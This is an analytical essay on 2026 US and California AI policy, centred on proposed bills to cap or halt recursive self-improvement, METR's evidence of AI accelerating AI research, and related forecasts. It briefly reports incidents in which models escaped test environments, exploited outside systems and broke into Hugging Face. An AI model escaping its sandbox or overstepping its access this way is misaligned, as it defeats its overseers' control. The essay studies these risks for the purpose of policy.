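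An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Congress can preempt state law, but an agency can do so only with authority from Congress. The privacy group EPIC takes this view in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order. The administration can still pressure states, because lawsuits are expensive to defend and broadband money matters to rural areas.

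The administration has taken some action on frontier models. Shortly before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. The export-control directive on two Anthropic models followed in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency procedure. This requirement might not have prevented the Anthropic directive, since it would apply only if the government had acted because of such a risk.

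Trump's public statements then changed several times within ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

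In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

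The later statements are compatible, since a president can believe both that AI is dangerous and that governments should manage it through intelligence agencies and voluntary reviews instead of binding rules. The September remark is harder to reconcile with them, because there would be little reason to set up a task force on superintelligence if its dangers were imaginary. The tone changed more than the policy did, as none of these statements imposed a duty on a developer.

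The midterm elections in November may matter more, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for lighter rules and points out that any bill must survive a likely veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict law would need many Republican votes. A bill with federal audits and broad preemption might get Trump's signature, but it could lose the support of Democrats who want to keep the state laws.

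## Proposed limits on self-improving AI and superintelligence

Asilomar principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve themselves, but it doesn't name any. The state laws passed since then let developers set the pace of this work and mainly require them to publish a safety framework and follow it. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced bills that would let the state slow or halt the work. By then there was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development.

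### How the feedback loop would work

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI develops better AI, which then develops even better AI, with little human work. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each generation shortens the time needed to develop the next.

Suppose developers need 12 months to build a new generation. If every generation halves the time needed for the next one, the total never exceeds two years, however many generations follow:

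12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months

No real system could follow this pattern forever, because a training run takes some minimum time on any set of chips. Suppose instead that three of the 12 months are spent on training runs and experiments that better researchers cannot shorten, and only the remaining nine months are halved each time.

Progress might also not accelerate. If each generation makes research twice as fast, but the next improvement takes twice as much research to find, the wait stays at 12 months. It would also stay at 12 months if progress depended entirely on computing power that AI could not increase.

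| Months needed for | Everything halves | Three months are fixed | Constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 5.25 | 12 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 4.1 | 12 |
| Total | 22.5 | 28.9 | 48 |

If three months of each AI generation's development time cannot be shortened, the wait between generations shrinks towards three months and never falls below that. This is far from an intelligence explosion, but three generations could still appear during a nine-month legislative session.

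### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the assessment. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster compute growth did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

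The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

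Under Anthropic's own policy, the company's strictest promises apply once AI has probably doubled the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

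Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR tried again with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. The people who would gain most from AI were probably the least willing to give it up, so the new results likely understated the benefit.

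METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times as fast

This compares two models on one task with an easily measured result. It can't show how much AI helps with choosing what to research.

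### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, sharply shortened its own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. One can reproduce this by treating AI as responsible for 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale:

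2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

All the forecasters in the group now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

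Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had been less certain six weeks earlier, when he put the chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent, and their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave a chance of under 4 percent for so large a speed-up by November. That underestimate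 is a good reason to distrust the model's precise dates.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Computing power is the most obvious limit on self-improving AI. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that AI speeds up research but does not by itself give a company more chips or data. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, and all their experiments compete for the same limited compute. Similarly, if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time.

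Linch uses this to argue that AI must be speeding up research work by far more than a factor of two, since overall progress has doubled. But the same point also suggests that the next doubling will be harder, because it would take another very large gain in research work.

The work that AI doesn't speed up is a second limit on the pace of AI research. The discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, includes a simple version of the argument. Suppose researchers spend four hours a day writing code and four on other work, such as deciding what to test, and that every project needs equal amounts of both. If AI eliminated the coding time, they could spend all eight hours on the other work, but they would finish only twice as many projects. A larger gain would require AI to take over some of the other work too.

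This is partly happening, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's measurements of how coding agents speed up its research and where they still perform inconsistently. METR's evidence likewise comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks.

However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this one of the report's central conclusions. There could still be a bottleneck that nobody will notice until progress slows, but a legislator who counted on one would be making the kind of assumption that capability caution warns against. Expecting the acceleration to compound would also be a strong assumption. Cotra calculates that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within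 a year.

### The calls for prohibition in 2025

Two public appeals had already asked governments to prohibit some kinds of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out on 22 September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. More than 200 people signed it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates, the former presidents Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

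The organisers left the exact limits to governments but suggested examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The second proposal is more specific than principle 22, but a company could comply by having a manager approve each round of improvement, even if the manager didn't understand the proposed changes.

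Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He was not replying specifically to the appeal, but an agreement would achieve little without the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers.

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence a month later, in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

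The statement is much stricter than the institute's 2017 principles. Asilomar principle 19 treats a lack of consensus as a reason to avoid strong assumptions about what AI can do. The new statement treats a lack of consensus about safety as a reason to forbid building superintelligence. The prohibition would hold for as long as experts disagree about the danger, even if nobody has shown that the danger is large, so in practice it could last a very long time.

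Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently left the White House, complained that the statement was too vague to turn into policy and did not define superintelligence. The second complaint is only partly fair, since the preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. But regulators could not use that description to decide whether to allow a training run, because nobody knows in advance exactly how capable the resulting model will be. The two conditions are also hard to apply, because the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or how to measure public support.

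Scientists may also be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying systems close to it. They can test methods of control on weaker models, but a method that works on a model less capable than its supervisors might fail on one that is more capable. Supporters of the prohibition would probably answer that this is why nobody should build superintelligence yet.

A federal bill of September 2026 would go further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A permanent ban avoids arguments about whether the conditions for lifting a ban have been met, but it would also forbid a system that everyone agreed was safe.

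### What California's administration recommended

California's proposals mostly regulate the process of building more capable AI rather than a hypothetical end product. On 18 November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI and law, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

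*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarises the recommendations. The state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Companies should be open about how far they have automated their research.

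These recommendations go well beyond SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, partly for lack of evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. His administration now says it made the recommendations because of dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside systems, and because companies are trying to use AI to build new AI.

### The bills of 7 December 2026

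All the California bills are proposals, and legislators may change them substantially. AB 1, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced, would amend SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with resident evaluators and real enforcement, and with recursive self-improvement added as a catastrophic risk. AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act.

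The lower threshold would cover many more models, but the heaviest duties would apply only to "large" developers. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), these are developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so the new test would close that law's gap for well-funded laboratories with few sales.

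Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The assessment before internal use is essential for limiting self-improvement, because a company could use a model to build its successor long before releasing either. Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large developers and, unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, would not need the company's permission to be there.

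AB 1 would also cut the normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours, and to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would expand the definition of such incidents to cover the summer's loss-of-control cases, including the Hugging Face break-in. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that these could suspend a model's training, use or release.

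SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, is more aggressive. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then cap the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the office might also be able to limit how fast or how far capabilities advance.

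If the state delayed a new model's use in research by two months, for example, evaluators could use that time to look for hidden faults before the model helped build its successor. The delay would also set a minimum time between generations, like the three fixed months in the earlier example. The legislature would not need to predict when self-improvement will accelerate rapidly, because officials could tighten the limits as the monthly reports came in.

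According to Mowshowitz, SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns. Mowshowitz believes a fourth bill, SB 13, would build on AB 1.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27 with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Bonta also co-authored ACR 215 in 2018, so he has now supported both principle 22 and bills that would put something like it into force. Nate Soares, who wanted a version of the Asilomar principles with "more teeth", has also welcomed the bills.

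But Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 gives the weaknesses of SB 53 and the incidents of 2026 as the reasons for the bill, and does not cite the Asilomar principles. Becker told reporters that capabilities were "outpacing our ability to control" AI, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and Bonta spoke of existing laws and emerging risks. These reasons and the state's November report are enough to explain the bills without any influence from the principles.

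### Defining self-improvement and measuring compute

Any limit on self-improvement needs a definition of the term, and whether self-improvement has begun depends on the definition used. The governor's office describes a model that can design its own successor "without human input". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly mean the full automation of AI research and development. Linch uses the term for any runaway loop in which current AI speeds up the training of future models, and thinks it is already well under way.

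A company could easily evade the narrow definition by keeping a few employees to approve the AI agents' work. The broad definition could cover a programmer who uses AI to fix a bug in a training script. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses how to separate routine AI development from the kind that needs stronger safeguards. The definition matters most for a moratorium such as SB 11, which would make whatever counts as self-improvement illegal.

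SB 27 partly avoids the problem by limiting compute instead. Chips and running hours are easier to count than degrees of automation. However, Mowshowitz describes its limits on AI research as proportional, which would weaken them for a growing company. If a developer could spend at most 40 percent of its compute on research and then doubled its total from 100 units to 200:

40% × 100 = 40 units

40% × 200 = 80 units

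The developer would have doubled its research while complying throughout. A cap on the absolute amount would prevent this, but it would need frequent updates, and better algorithms would still let researchers do more with the same compute. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about the proportional caps in SB 27.

The categories are also open to dispute. Training a model to find security flaws could count as reducing risk, researching new capabilities or improving a product for customers. A developer would have an incentive to call it risk reduction, particularly if the state required a minimum share for that category. Evaluators would need access to individual training jobs and enough expertise to tell what each was for.

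### Relocation, preemption and time

A single state's limits might also push developers elsewhere. They can already train models in other states, so the law would have to apply to a company wherever it trains. Leaving California would mean moving thousands of specialists, and might not help if the law also covered companies that sell there. But a stricter cap would give developers more reason to try. Limits that slowed only American developers could also let Chinese ones catch up. Lifland and colleagues accept that an international agreement would be best, but point out that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Hurrying to build one first might therefore not prevent China from getting it.

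California also has an unusual advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. A shared limit would ease each company's fear of falling behind if it slows down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who appeared with Becker, said companies skip basic safety practices because of this fear. Some in the industry seem to agree, since OpenAI employees have publicly supported the bills and Microsoft has proposed graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research.

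Federal preemption could undo all of these limits. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI. The cap in SB 27 seems especially vulnerable to preemption because it regulates development directly.

Timing may be the most practical difficulty. The new session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, not Newsom, would have to sign the bills. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passed it as an urgency measure. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If he is right, the limits could take effect after the process they were meant to control had started.
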